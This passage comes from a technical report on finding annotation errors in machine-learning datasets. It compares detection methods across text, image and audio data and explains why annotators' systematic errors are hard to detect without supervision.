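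Both scores are assigned to a word as a whole, so they don't show which of its labels is wrong. When Klie and colleagues implemented them, they gave the lowest possible score to every occurrence with the word's most common label, so that only the rarer labels look suspicious. This works for "centennial", where the tagging instructions require a noun and the four adjectives are errors. For the two company names, the instructions don't settle which tag is right. Following the majority would make "Brothers" singular and "Motors" plural, so each name would be labelled consistently but the two would differ. Dickinson and Meurers counted the errors across all such cases and found 362 if the singular is right and 369 if the plural is right. The counts show that the labelling is inconsistent, but someone has to decide what the rule should be.

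### The benchmark of 18 methods

Until 2022, researchers mostly tested each new method on its own dataset. Klie and colleagues reimplemented 18 methods and ran them on nine English datasets, with labels on whole texts, single words or spans such as names. Three of the datasets had injected random errors: ATIS (requests for travel information), SST (film reviews) and GUM (parts of speech). The other six had human errors: IMDb (film reviews), Plank (parts of speech in tweets), CoNLL-2003 and three sets of crowdsourced labels for the details in short requests. They used ten-fold cross-validation for methods that rely on a trained model.

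The benchmark's neural networks are small by current standards, so it is now a historical baseline. The table shows the main results, with F1 scores for methods that flag labels and average precision for methods that rank them, so its two halves are not directly comparable. The harmonic mean is an average over the datasets that drops sharply if a method fails on even one of them.

| Method | Basis of suspicion | Harmonic mean | GUM (random errors) | CoNLL-2003 (human errors) |
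|---|---|---|---|---|
| *F1* | | | | |
| Retagging | a classifier predicts another label | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.32 |
| Label aggregation | repeated, slightly varied predictions point to another label | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Diverse ensemble | most of several different models disagree | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.28 |
| Confident learning | probabilities compared with class thresholds | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Projection ensemble | many simple classifiers, each with its own version of the embedding, disagree | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
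| Variation n-grams | other label in the same context | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.02 |
| *Average precision* | | | | |
| Classification uncertainty | low probability for the given label | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.17 |
| Borda count | combined ranking of three good scorers | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| Data maps | low average probability during training | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.14 |
| Weighted discrepancy | label counts of the word | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
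| Label entropy | label counts of the word | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| Nearest-neighbour entropy | mixed labels among the neighbours | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.12 |

Retagging, the simplest model-based method, did best among the methods that flag items. Among those that score items, Leitner spotter, which shows the model difficult items more often during training, had the highest harmonic mean, 0.46. But it ran only on the three datasets of whole texts, and the Borda count had a higher harmonic mean on those three, 0.51. Not counting variation n-grams, four methods had harmonic means of 0.08 or less. One of them was prediction margin, which measures how close the probabilities of the model's two most likely labels are and ignores the annotator's label.

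Nearest-neighbour entropy also ignores the item's own label. It measures only how mixed the labels around an item are, so a wrong label surrounded by ten correct ones gets the least suspicious score possible, while a correct label in a mixed neighbourhood looks suspicious. Klie and colleagues attribute the method's poor result to unsuitable embeddings and to distances becoming uninformative in high dimensions. Ignoring the item's own label is probably just as important. The result of 0.12 is therefore weak evidence against the nearest-neighbour vote, which compares an item's label with its neighbours' labels and did well on images.

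Random errors were generally much easier to find than human ones. The clearest comparison is between the two part-of-speech datasets, where classification uncertainty scored 0.98 on the random errors in GUM and 0.42 on the human errors in Plank. Plank had more than twice the share of errors, which should have made a high score easier. Retagging, however, scored only 0.34 on the random errors in SST, about the same as its 0.33 on the human errors in IMDb, and it reached 0.70 on the human errors in one of the crowdsourced sets. Scores also depend on how well a classifier can learn the task, because one that often misjudges film reviews will wrongly flag many correct labels whatever the source of the errors.

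Klie and colleagues also tested whether cross-validation is worth doing ten training runs instead of one. Without it, the recall of retagging fell by 0.30 on CoNLL-2003 and by 0.82 on SST, because the models reproduced the wrong labels they had been trained on. Data maps need only one training run and did nearly as well as classification uncertainty. This fits the later finding by Pickler and colleagues that a model's training history can replace held-out predictions.

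Better classifiers usually made better detectors. Retagging was a partial exception, since on words and spans the weakest models often found the most errors. A weak model's predictions differ from the labels more often, so retagging flags more labels, both wrong and correct.

### Why frequent inconsistencies are hard to find

CoNLL-2003 was among the hardest datasets in the benchmark, so Klie and colleagues examined its errors one by one. They sorted the 293 labels that differed from a corrected edition by how many of the 16 applicable methods found them. For methods that rank labels, they counted the top 10 per cent as found. An error was easy if at least half of the methods found it, medium if at least a quarter but fewer than half did, and hard otherwise. There were 50 easy errors, 78 medium ones and 165 hard ones.

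Inconsistencies made up half of the easy group and about three quarters of the hard group. Most of them concerned sports teams. When "Japan" means the national football team, it is an organisation under the corrected labels, but annotators had sometimes labelled such names as places. The next table gives the percentage of plain errors and inconsistencies that some of the methods found:

| Method | Medium: errors | Medium: inconsistencies | Hard: errors | Hard: inconsistencies |
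|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification uncertainty | 94 | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| Retagging | 82 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| Confident learning | 40 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Projection ensemble | 82 | 52 | 65 | 9 |
| Nearest-neighbour entropy | 22 | 44 | 17 | 14 |
| Label entropy | 0 | 63 | 0 | 4 |
| Weighted discrepancy | 0 | 63 | 0 | 4 |

The methods rank in nearly opposite order in the first two columns. Classification uncertainty found almost all the medium errors but only about a third of the medium inconsistencies, while the two counting methods found no medium errors but nearly two thirds of the inconsistencies.

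Retagging can fail on a frequent inconsistency because the classifier learns it as a rule. Suppose a corpus mentions football clubs named after cities 100 times, and annotators labelled 60 of the mentions as places and 40, correctly, as organisations. A classifier trained on nine tenths of this data learns that a city name in a match report is usually a place. It then predicts "place" for the remaining tenth, which agrees with the wrong labels and contradicts the correct ones, so retagging would flag many of the correct labels. Cross-validation doesn't prevent this because every tenth of the data has the same pattern.

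Counting can still work here because it treats each name separately. If "Leeds" is labelled "organisation" nine times and "place" three times, label entropy flags the three "place" labels, even though "place" is the more common label for clubs in general. But if "Derby" is labelled "place" ten times and "organisation" twice, it flags the two correct labels. Counting helps only where the correct label is in the majority for that name. It also doesn't distinguish the club from the city, so it would wrongly flag "place" in a sentence about the streets of Leeds. Variation n-grams avoid this by comparing contexts, but in CoNLL-2003 the same name rarely occurs twice between the same two words, and the method found only 11 per cent of even the easy inconsistencies.

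Some of these percentages may be misleading. Projection ensemble has an unfair advantage because the corrected edition came from people who checked the labels it had flagged, so most of the errors it missed are absent from the test. The difficulty groups also depend on which methods took part. Label entropy and weighted discrepancy use the same counts and found the same share of errors in every group, so an inconsistency that both detect needs only two more methods to count as medium. That probably inflates their 63 per cent. The contrast with the model-based methods is too large for this to explain fully, and Klie and colleagues sensibly recommend using both kinds together.

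Even so, every method missed most of the hard inconsistencies. Nearest-neighbour entropy found the most, at 14 per cent, but it ranks so many correct labels among the likeliest errors that its average precision on this corpus was only 0.12.

The benchmark also left out a common kind of inconsistency, in where a name begins and ends. Bernier-Colborne and Vajjala (2024), in *Annotation Errors and NER*, looked for it in OntoNotes 5.0, a collection of English texts labelled with 18 types of names, dates and amounts. They used frequency counts to find names containing surprising words, such as words usually found outside names, and corrected the errors by hand. This changed about 10 per cent of the sentences. In the training data, 6,171 of the corrections moved a name's boundaries without changing its type, and 428 changed only the type.

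Many labels wrongly included the word "the". Under the OntoNotes guidelines, annotators should mark only "US" in "the US". The counts gave the two researchers over 20,000 distinct names to inspect in the training data, and as they read through them, they noticed that the same few corrections kept coming up. They then wrote a script that found every name beginning with "the" or "a", apart from dates and times, and had a person confirm each change. Checking several thousand of these changes took about an hour. The error is hard for a classifier to detect because it is so frequent, but its frequency also made it quick to fix once somebody had compared the labels with the guidelines.

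### Tracing a model's mistakes back to the labels

Someone who notices that a model keeps mistaking sports teams for places could also start from those mistakes and search for the training labels that caused them. Influence functions do this. The influence of a training example on a test example is the change in the test loss that would follow from removing the training example and training again. Since retraining for every example would take far too long, researchers approximate it from gradients, which show how each loss changes with the model's parameters $\theta$:

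$$I = -\,\nabla_\theta \ell_{\text{test}}^{\top}\; H^{-1}\; \nabla_\theta \ell_{\text{train}}$$

Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. With this sign convention, a positive value means that the training example increases the test loss. If the value is positive and the test label is known to be correct, the training label may be wrong.

Jain, Wallace and colleagues (2022), in *Influence Functions for Sequence Tagging Models*, adapted the method to labels on parts of a sentence, so that it traces a mistake to a single word and not just to a whole document. To make the computation affordable, they left out $H$ and used only the parameters of the final layer. Apart from a term for the order of neighbouring labels, the influence of one word on another then becomes

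$$I = -\,(e_{\text{test}} \cdot e_{\text{train}})\,(f_{\text{test}} \cdot f_{\text{train}})$$

where $f$ is a word's embedding and $e$ is the difference between its label (1 for the given class, 0 for the others) and the predicted probabilities.

The word "Manchester" in the name of a club should be labelled "organisation", but the model gives that label a probability of 0.2 and "place" 0.8, so $e_{\text{test}}$ is (0.8, −0.8). A similar club name in the training data is wrongly labelled "place", and the model has learned to give that label a probability of 0.9, so $e_{\text{train}}$ is (−0.1, 0.1). If the product of the embeddings is 1, the influence is +0.16. A detector that looks for improbable labels would miss this error because the model gives the wrong label a high probability. The influence is positive because the method compares the label with a correct label elsewhere.

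Jain and colleagues tested whether this helps with systematic errors in particular. They started from the corrected CoNLL-2003, which consistently labels sports teams as organisations, and put the old error back into 20 of the 105 training documents that began with the word "SOCCER". In those 20, they relabelled a word as a place if it was labelled as part of an organisation and was also the name of a city. In 100 other documents, they gave every name a random label. They then ranked the training documents by how suspicious they were, using influence functions and simpler scores such as the average loss.

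Influence functions did slightly worse than the simpler scores on the random errors but much better on the sports teams, though Jain and colleagues show the sports-team results only as curves. Tracing the errors to single words worked only slightly better than the ordinary version for whole documents.

The influence functions had ten held-out soccer documents with correct labels, while the simpler scores had no trusted labels, so the comparison was uneven and the influence method is not unsupervised by this report's definition. Ten documents take little work to label, but somebody had to know to look at soccer. In a separate test on the original errors in CoNLL-2003, with ten corrected examples, ranking by average loss worked about as well as influence. Only 20 of the 105 soccer documents had the error, so most of the club names in the training data were still labelled correctly, and the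 experiment doesn't show what happens when the wrong label dominates.

Tracing errors to single words was more useful in a second case. EBM-NLP contains summaries of clinical trials in which crowd workers marked the treatments. Some workers included the dose and some did not, while the medical experts who labelled the test set left it out. For each dose that the model wrongly marked as part of a treatment, Jain and colleagues checked whether the most helpful and the most harmful training examples treated doses differently, which would reveal the inconsistency. They did for 98 per cent of the doses with word-level influence and for 35 per cent with ordinary influence. A simple search for the two most similar words with different labels reached 88 per cent. When the method had to identify the dose itself and not only the right example, word-level influence reached 85 per cent and the similarity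 search 83 per cent. The similarity search is simpler, but it requires someone to suspect an inconsistency already.

### Language models as annotators and checkers

The older methods are still in use. For *Enhancing Knowledge Entity Relation Extraction in Abstracts and Full-text Content* (2026), a master's student checked every label that a model had mispredicted in ten-fold cross-validation on a set of academic articles. This catches errors where the model's prediction differs from the label. If the annotators made the same mistake often enough for the model to learn it, the model's predictions matched the wrong labels, so the student did not check them.

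Large language models could in principle avoid this, because they don't have to learn the task from the noisy labels. But recent research on CoNLL-2003 and similar corpora mostly measures how well they label text themselves, which is only indirect evidence of how well they would find other people's errors. *Towards DS-NER* (2025) reports that a language model correctly tagged nearly all the places and persons in CoNLL-2003. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how well the model tags the sports teams, which are organisations. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) reports F1 scores between 75.1 and 85.0 for language-model labels on a subset of the corpus, and a large share of the errors often came from choosing the wrong type of name.

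At that level, comparing a language model's labels with the annotators' would produce many false alarms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 names have a wrong label and the model labels 85 per cent of names correctly, whether or not the annotator did. It would disagree with about 140 of the 950 correct labels. Even if it also disagreed with all 50 wrong ones, only about a quarter of the disagreements would be real errors.

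Language models also make systematic errors. On the multilingual texts of *Universal NER v2* (2026), they did not follow the instruction to label geopolitical entities, such as countries, as organisations rather than places. The sports-team problem involves the same two labels. A model that makes this error could well agree with annotators who labelled a national team as a place, and comparing their labels would then not reveal the mistake.

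How a model is asked to check labels also affects the results. *Scaling Performance and Low-Resource Annotation with Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that a language model introduced mistakes that noticeably lowered recall when it was simply asked to correct a set of name labels. Separate checks for names that should not be there, missing names and wrong types were meant to prevent this. The labels came from a language model, so it is not yet clear whether separate checks would work on human inconsistencies. Asking the model how sure it is may not be a reliable way to find errors either. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026), a model's stated confidence identified the problematic items in one run but was no use in another, where the model was overconfident.

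## Can they find what annotators left out?

Omissions can far outnumber wrong labels. Sieberichs and colleagues counted the changes in a corrected edition of the photo set VOC2012. The new edition added boxes for 3,215 overlooked objects, moved 53 misplaced boxes and changed 13 wrong classes.

The corrections came from Hasty, an annotation software company whose own figures differ. According to Hasty's *How We Cleaned Up PASCAL and Improved mAP By 13%* (2022), reviewers added 6,600 missing annotations on 1,140 images and relabelled more than 500 objects, after noticing that the original annotators used "sofa" and "chair" interchangeably. For only the images in the official training and test split, Hasty gives about 3,000 new labels and 190 fixed ones. That is closer to the count of 3,215, but Sieberichs and colleagues describe an edition with 17,119 images, nearly the whole collection. Omissions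 outnumber other corrections by between 13 and 49 to one, depending on the figures used.

None of these is a complete count. The reviewers corrected only the images that Hasty's software had flagged for possible errors, and they left out objects deep in the background. A detector trained on the corrected edition had a mean average precision (a standard measure of detection accuracy) of 0.49, up from 0.42. However, Hasty had corrected the validation images too, so part of the gain may come from a fairer test.

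### From an image to a list of suspects

An overlooked horse has no annotation for a neighbour vote or a classifier to score. Checking every place where a box could go is not practical, because a photo of 500 by 375 pixels has nearly 9 billion possible boxes. A method therefore needs a shortlist, which it can make in four steps:

1. Propose candidate segments without looking at the image's annotations.
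2. Score each candidate by how much it resembles the things annotators are supposed to mark.
3. Match the candidates to the existing annotations and drop those that match.
4. Rank the remaining candidates by score.

Suppose annotators had to box every vehicle and pedestrian in a set of street photos, and in one photo they boxed only a parked car. A segmentation program outlines five things in that photo. It scores each one by finding the ten most similar segments in other photos and counting how many of those the annotators marked.

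| Candidate | Overlap with the car's box | Similar segments marked elsewhere | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parked car | 0.82 | 10 of 10 | matched, dropped |
| Pedestrian in front of the car | 0.19 | 9 of 10 | rank 1 |
| Distant van | 0 | 7 of 10 | rank 2 |
| Post box | 0 | 2 of 10 | rank 3 |
| Patch of wet road | 0 | 0 of 10 | rank 4 |

The program matches a candidate to an annotated box if their overlap (shared area divided by combined area) is at least 0.5. Its box for the car is the same size as the annotators' but 20 pixels further right, so the two share 18,000 of 22,000 pixels, an overlap of 0.82, and they match. The pedestrian's box is 40 pixels wide and 120 high. Most of it lies inside the annotators' box for the car, but the two share only 4,000 of 20,800 pixels, an overlap of 0.19, so the pedestrian stays on the list. With a threshold of 0.15, the program would have matched the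 pedestrian to the car and missed the omission.

### Using a detector to propose the boxes

Many methods combine the first two steps in an object detector, a model that draws boxes and gives each one a class and a confidence. *ObjectLab* (Tkachenko, Thyagarajan and Mueller, 2023) uses one, trained with five-fold cross-validation, to look for overlooked objects, misplaced boxes and wrong classes.

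For overlooked objects, ObjectLab considers only predicted boxes with a confidence above 0.95. The score of such a box depends on its similarity to the nearest annotated box of the same class, and a low score is suspicious. If the image has no annotated box of that class, the score is

$$q = s_{\min}\,(1-\hat{p})$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the confidence and $s_{\min}$ is the lowest similarity between any predicted and annotated box in the dataset. In one photo from COCO, a large collection with 80 classes of object, the annotators missed a fire hydrant that the detector found with a confidence of 0.998. The score is then 0.002 times an already small number.

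ObjectLab combines the box scores into one score per image, using an average that gives low scores more weight. If an image has one correct box with a score of 0.9 and one overlooked object with a score of 0, the image scores 0.26. With ten such boxes and one overlooked object, it scores 0.72. An omission is therefore harder to notice in a crowded image, where annotators are probably most likely to overlook something.

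Tkachenko and colleagues tested ObjectLab on COCO's 118,000 training images. Of the 100 images it ranked as most suspicious, 71 had an annotation error, compared with 22 when images were ranked by the detector's ordinary accuracy on each one. They also tested it on 2,171 COCO images that two other groups had annotated again, of which 251 had errors. ObjectLab's average precision was 0.37 with a strong detector and 0.27 with a weaker one. A simpler method that divides each image into tiles scored 0.28 with both, so ObjectLab's advantage depended on the detector. These results combine the three kinds of error and don't show how well ObjectLab finds omissions alone. After looking through images at the top, middle and bottom of the ranking, they estimate that 5 per cent of COCO images have an overlooked object, 3 per cent a misplaced box and 0.7 per cent a wrong class.

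Measuring recall on real omissions requires finding nearly all of them first. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, did this for pedestrians in 1,497 of the KITTI street scenes. Several people searched every image for unmarked humans. For each box, 11 people then judged whether it contained a real human, and 11 judged what the person was doing. The researchers used these answers to calculate the probability that the box showed a pedestrian. In a random sample of 200 images, this procedure had missed about 0.5 per cent of the pedestrians.

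The original annotators had marked 896 pedestrians in these scenes. They had overlooked another 683 if every box with a probability of at least 0.5 counts, whatever its size, but only 42 if the probability must be at least 0.8 and the person must be at least 40 pixels tall and outside the regions that KITTI labels "Don't Care".

The main test was limited to errors with a probability above 0.8 and a height of at least 25 pixels. There were 330 of these, of which 218 were overlooked pedestrians and 112 were pedestrians with badly fitting boxes. Even when every predicted box counted, however low its confidence, the detector YOLOX found 186 errors (missing 44 per cent) and Cascade R-CNN found 260 (missing 21 per cent). Under looser rules, which included smaller people, the detectors missed up to 66 per cent of the errors. A better ranking would not recover the missed errors, because it can only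 reorder the boxes that the detector has proposed.

ObjectLab did much worse than the other methods in this test. The researchers suggest this was because they had removed its confidence threshold of 0.95. But with that threshold, the detectors would have found very few of the errors.

### Learning from deliberate errors

A model can also learn to recognise annotation errors from artificial examples. In *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025), Penquitt, Riedlinger and colleagues randomly deleted some annotations, changed the class of others and added some for objects that did not exist. They then trained a model to outline these errors, without anyone having to check labels for the training. The model's input was the image, the altered annotations, the predictions of a reference model trained on the original task, and a map of the differences between the annotations and the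 predictions.

On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes in which annotators assigned a class to every region, the model found 96 per cent of the artificial errors, and 40 per cent of its proposals were right. To test it on real errors, the researchers built a benchmark of 459 by reviewing proposals from an older method, which yielded 228, and from their own, which yielded another 231. Their model found 323 of these, or 70 per cent, but raised 4,568 false alarms. Only 6.6 per cent of its proposals were right, so a reviewer would have to check about 15 to find one error. The older method found 60 per cent of the errors with similar precision.

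True recall is probably below 70 per cent, because the benchmark contains only errors that at least one of the two methods found. The benchmark also mixes omissions with wrong classes and labels for objects that aren't there, so it gives no recall figure for omissions alone.

The drop from artificial to real errors is not surprising, because training assumes that the original annotations are correct. A pedestrian the annotators overlooked is therefore treated as correctly unmarked background. The artificial errors were also random deletions, so they did not imitate the annotators' habits. When the researchers left the image out of the input, the model did slightly better on the artificial errors. This suggests that it mostly learns which disagreements between the reference model and the annotations are likely to be errors. If the reference model also misses an object, there is no disagreement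 to learn from.

### Looking for images that are hard to learn

Kim, Munsif and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Labeling Driven Refinement of Benchmark Object Detection Datasets*, used a detector's training losses to find faulty COCO images. They saw the loss jump clearly when an image contained an unannotated object. For every image, they recorded four kinds of loss and the size of their gradients. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, to learn what these eight numbers usually look like. They treated an image as suspicious if the autoencoder reconstructed its numbers badly.

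With the raw numbers, this method had an F1 of 0.64. The ordinary loss for box positions does not count predicted boxes that match no annotation, although a missing annotation produces such boxes. Kim and colleagues therefore multiplied that loss by one plus the number of unmatched boxes. This and other adjustments raised F1 to 0.70, and tuning the weights of the eight numbers raised it to 0.71.

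These scores come from comparing the flags with the judgement of one human expert, who checked the whole dataset. The tuned version used that judgement to choose its weights, so it is not fully unsupervised. The cut-off was also favourable, because the method flagged the most suspicious 35 per cent of images, almost exactly the share that the expert considered faulty. Someone without such a check would not know that share. Flagging 35 per cent at random would give an F1 of 0.35, so the autoencoder learned something useful. But it only flags whole images, and a reviewer still has to find out what is wrong with them.

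Kim and colleagues say that 44.9 per cent of the images are erroneous. That total includes 11,776 images that the method flagged but the expert considered correct. Without them, the share is 34.8 per cent. This is still far above ObjectLab's estimates, probably because the expert was much stricter.

Their program then reannotated the flagged images. It ran a detector on six flipped or resized versions of each image, looked for boxes that appeared in at least four of them, and checked the less certain ones with a separate classifier. Boxes around people rose from 262,465 to 435,252, and boxes around bananas from 9,458 to 49,705. Not every added box marks an object that annotators missed, because COCO sometimes has one box around a whole group, and the new edition splits some groups into separate objects. A model also drew the new boxes, so some of them may be wrong.

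### Separating birdsong from noise

Sound archives often lack annotations of when each sound occurs in a recording. Xeno-Canto, a large online archive, gives the species of bird for each recording but not the times at which it sings. *Unsupervised classification to improve the quality of a bird song recording dataset* (Michaud, Sueur and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that adds these times. The program turns a recording into a spectrogram, which shows how loud each pitch is at each moment, and draws boxes around the patches that stand out from the background. It provisionally labels each box with the recording's species. Many of the boxes contain other birds, traffic or unrecognisable fragments, so the program then has to separate the labelled species' song from everything else.

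It does this with DBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups of similar items. The program describes each box by 49 numbers, mostly the strength of different patterns in the spectrogram, and DBSCAN measures the distances between boxes. A box is a core point if at least a minimum number of boxes, called MinPts, lie within a distance called Eps. Core points within Eps of each other join the same cluster, and any other box within Eps of a core point joins that point's cluster. Boxes in no cluster are outliers. The user doesn't have to choose the number of clusters in advance.

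Suppose the recordings of one species give 80 boxes and MinPts is 8. If 60 boxes contain similar song notes and 20 contain assorted noises, the notes form a cluster and the noises become outliers. Michaud and colleagues kept the largest cluster as song and treated everything else as noise.

They tested the method on 44 common European species, with 20 short extracts for each. An expert classified all 5,315 boxes as song or noise. For comparison, they used BirdNET, a supervised neural network that recognises 984 species. The table gives the median share of noise among the boxes that each method accepted as song:

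| Test recordings | Before sorting | DBSCAN | BirdNET |
|---|---|---|---|
| New recordings of the 22 species used to set up the method | 35.5% | 13.5% | 14.5% |
| Recordings of 22 other species | 48% | 33.5% | 23% |

DBSCAN did about as well as BirdNET on the familiar species, although it discarded more of the real song, and it did clearly worse on the other species. Michaud and colleagues had used the expert's labels for the familiar species to set MinPts at 10 per cent of the boxes, so DBSCAN had some help from trusted labels.

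DBSCAN did better than BirdNET on species with less than 20 per cent initial noise and worse on those with more than 40 per cent. For the little owl, DBSCAN raised the share of noise from 58 to 75 per cent. If another sound recurs more often than the song, it can form the largest cluster, and the algorithm then keeps that sound and discards the song.

The expert judged only the boxes the program drew, so the results don't show how much song it missed. The program also ignored any sound shorter than 0.36 seconds, which is a sensible way to reduce noise but could miss species with very short calls.

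### Missing names and relations in text

Missing names are easier to check for than missing boxes because every word already has a label, even if that label only means "not part of a name". An omitted name is therefore a wrong label on one or more words, which the usual methods can score. For example, counting labels can reveal an unmarked "GMT" in CoNLL-2003 if annotators marked it as a name in most other sentences. Counting would miss the error if they had never marked it, because all the labels would agree.

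Missed relations between names are harder to find. Annotators may have to record that a person works for a company or that one company owns another, and they usually list only the relations they notice. A document with 20 names has 380 ordered pairs of names, and every pair not on the list counts as unrelated. The pairs are the candidates, so proposing them is simple, but nearly all of them really are unrelated. Suppose the annotators missed 2 relations in each document and a classifier finds both. If it also wrongly proposes a relation for 2 per cent of the unrelated pairs, it raises about 7 false alarms per document.

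### When annotators always leave out the same thing

In the street photo, the pedestrian ranked first because annotators had marked nine of the ten most similar segments elsewhere. If they had never marked anyone in a wheelchair, an overlooked wheelchair user would have no marked neighbours and would rank as low as the wet road.

A trained detector has the same problem. During training, a predicted box without a matching annotation counts as a mistake, so the detector learns to treat wheelchair users as background. Cross-validation doesn't help, as with frequent inconsistencies. When omissions are random, the detector still sees many correctly marked examples. But if annotators skip a fifth of all pedestrians at random, a well-calibrated detector will give even an obvious pedestrian a confidence of only about 0.8, so ObjectLab's threshold of 0.95 would exclude it.

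Positive-unlabelled learning is meant for data in which annotators marked only some of the objects they should have marked. It treats the unmarked segments as a mixture of background and missed objects. Let $y=1$ mean that a segment $x$ shows a pedestrian and $s=1$ that annotators marked it. If they mark only real pedestrians, then

$$P(s=1\mid x) = P(s=1\mid y=1,x)\;P(y=1\mid x)$$

The simplest version assumes that annotators mark every pedestrian with the same probability $c$, regardless of appearance. A classifier can learn $P(s=1\mid x)$, the probability that a segment is marked, from the existing annotations. Dividing its prediction by $c$ gives the probability that the segment shows a pedestrian. If pedestrians are easy to tell from background, the average prediction for marked pedestrians in held-out data is an estimate of $c$.

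Suppose 200 of 1,000 pedestrians are in wheelchairs, and annotators mark 800 of the 1,000. If they miss 200 at random, the classifier predicts about 0.8 for every clear pedestrian, marked or not. The estimate of $c$, which is the average prediction for marked pedestrians, is also 0.8, so the corrected probability is 1 and the 200 missing pedestrians go to the top of the list. If the annotators instead miss exactly the 200 in wheelchairs, the classifier predicts 1 for the others and 0 for wheelchair users. The estimate of $c$ is then 1, as if nothing were missing. Even with the true value of $c$, 0.8, the corrected probability for a wheelchair user would be 0. Letting the probability of being marked vary with $x$ doesn't solve this on its own, because pedestrians whom annotators always skip look the same in the annotations as background.

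Class-agnostic proposals, which outline objects without first classifying them, help find objects that annotators left out. *Decoupled Prototype Matching with Vision Foundation Models for Few-Shot Industrial Object Detection* (2026) points out that when a detector learns its proposals and classes together, the proposals favour the classes it saw in training. A general segmentation model such as SAM (Segment Anything) can still outline a wheelchair user whom the annotators ignored.

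But SAM will also outline wheels, windows and paving stones, and a further step is needed to decide which of these should have a box. Clustering the segments that match no annotation could show a reviewer 200 similar wheelchair users, but it would also show hundreds of lamp posts, which are correctly left out if the task covers only vehicles and pedestrians. A person who knows the instructions can tell the two cases apart at a glance, but the clusters alone don't distinguish them. *Annotator-Free Object Detection via Foundation Model Collaboration* (2026) avoids the need for annotations by using CLIP and other pretrained models to filter and label SAM's segments. The knowledge of what to mark then comes from outside models, so this is not unsupervised detection in the sense used here.

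The proposals can have gaps too. SAM's automatic mode starts from a regular grid of points, and *Adapting Frozen Promptable Segmenters to User-Defined Taxonomies via Few-Shot Proposal Learning* (2026) notes that this mode misses small, densely packed objects. That paper adds a second proposer trained on the annotator's own outlines, but this proposer could easily learn the annotator's omissions as well. People also tend to overlook small objects. Of the 683 pedestrians missing from the KITTI scenes' annotations under the loosest rules, 526 were less than 40 pixels tall.

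## Why do errors that annotators share escape detection?

Neighbour votes, cross-validated classifiers and positive-unlabelled learning all fail to flag a wrong label if annotators give it to every item of a certain kind. A better algorithm would not solve this, because such an error can leave the data exactly as they would be if the labels were correct.

### Two worlds with the same data

Consider again the invented set of 10,000 online comments, including 100 sarcastic insults that annotators labelled harmless. In one world, sarcastic insults count as abuse and the annotators got all 100 wrong. In another, the definition of abuse excludes sarcasm and they got all 100 right. The argument that no unsupervised method can tell these worlds apart has four steps:

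1. An unsupervised method computes its list of suspects from the items and their noisy labels alone.
2. Both worlds contain the same items with the same labels.
3. The method therefore produces the same list in both. If it uses random numbers, each possible list is equally probable in both.
4. The 100 labels are wrong in one world and right in the other. A list that includes them is mistaken in the second world, and a list that leaves them out is mistaken in the first.

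Outside information only helps if it depends on which of the two worlds is real. Most embeddings come from a model trained on other data, which is a possible objection to step 1. Such an embedding may place sarcastic insults close to open insults, and a neighbour vote would then flag the "harmless" labels on the sarcastic ones. But the embedding doesn't change with the definition of abuse, so the vote would flag the same labels in the world where they are correct.

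Similar items also don't always have the same label, because many concepts have exceptions. In a set of animal photos, whales look like large fish, but annotators who label all the whales "mammal" are right. A detector that flagged whales whose labels differ from those of similar-looking fish would flag correct labels. Collecting more data from the same annotators doesn't help either, because the new labels would follow the same pattern.

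Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable if different values of it would produce the same data. For an item $x$, the data can show at best how often annotators give each label to items like it:

$$P(\tilde{Y}=j \mid x) = \sum_i P(Y=i \mid x)\; T_{ij}(x)$$

Here $Y$ is the true class, $\tilde{Y}$ the noisy label and $T(x)$ the noise transition matrix for that item. The left side is observable, but both factors on the right are unknown. *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix* (Liu, 2022) gives a two-class example in which 70 per cent of the labels are positive. All such items may be positive, with annotators mislabelling 30 per cent of them. Or 70 per cent may be positive, with annotators mislabelling 10 per cent of those and 23.3 per cent of the rest, which also gives 0.63 + 0.07 = 0.70. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2023)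 constructs a similar pair of solutions for three classes.

The sarcastic comments are an extreme case because annotators labelled all of them "harmless". When annotators mislabel only some items of a kind, the labels conflict, and a detector can use the conflict as evidence of error. Whether this evidence is enough depends on how many items they mislabel.

### When most of the neighbours are wrong

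Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 similar comments that all belong to one true class. There are two possible labels, and annotators mislabel each comment independently with probability $e$. The ten nearest neighbours of each comment come from the same 1,000. The chance that at least six of the ten have the wrong label is

$$\sum_{m=6}^{10} \binom{10}{m}\, e^m (1-e)^{10-m}$$

The table shows this chance for four error rates. It also shows roughly how many labels a neighbour vote would flag if it skipped labels whose neighbours were split five to five.

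| Error rate in the group | At least six of ten neighbours wrong | Wrong labels flagged | Correct labels flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.6% | 193 of 200 | 5 of 800 |
| 40% | 17% | 253 of 400 | 100 of 600 |
| 60% | 63% | 100 of 600 | 253 of 400 |
| 90% | 99.8% | 0 of 900 | 100 of 100 |

A vote among neighbours works very well at an error rate of 20 per cent. At 90 per cent it accepts practically all the wrong labels and flags the few correct ones, so deleting the flagged labels would remove the last evidence of the error. Once the error rate exceeds one half, adding neighbours makes the vote less accurate. At 60 per cent, the chance of a wrong majority rises from 63 per cent with ten neighbours to about 90 per cent with fifty.

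Detection depends on the error rate among similar items, which can be very different from the rate in the whole dataset. If the 1,000 comments were part of a collection of 100,000 and all the other labels were correct, their 900 mistakes would give an overall error rate of 0.9 per cent, and most people would call the dataset clean.

With more than two classes, the vote can still pick the correct label at a higher error rate if the mistakes are scattered. Suppose there are ten classes, and annotators mislabel 60 per cent of a group but spread their mistakes evenly over the nine wrong classes. Each wrong label then makes up less than 7 per cent of the total, and the correct label is still the most common at 40 per cent. Systematic errors usually go to one wrong class, so that label can outnumber the correct one, which explains the decline that Sieberichs and colleagues measured under asymmetric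 noise.

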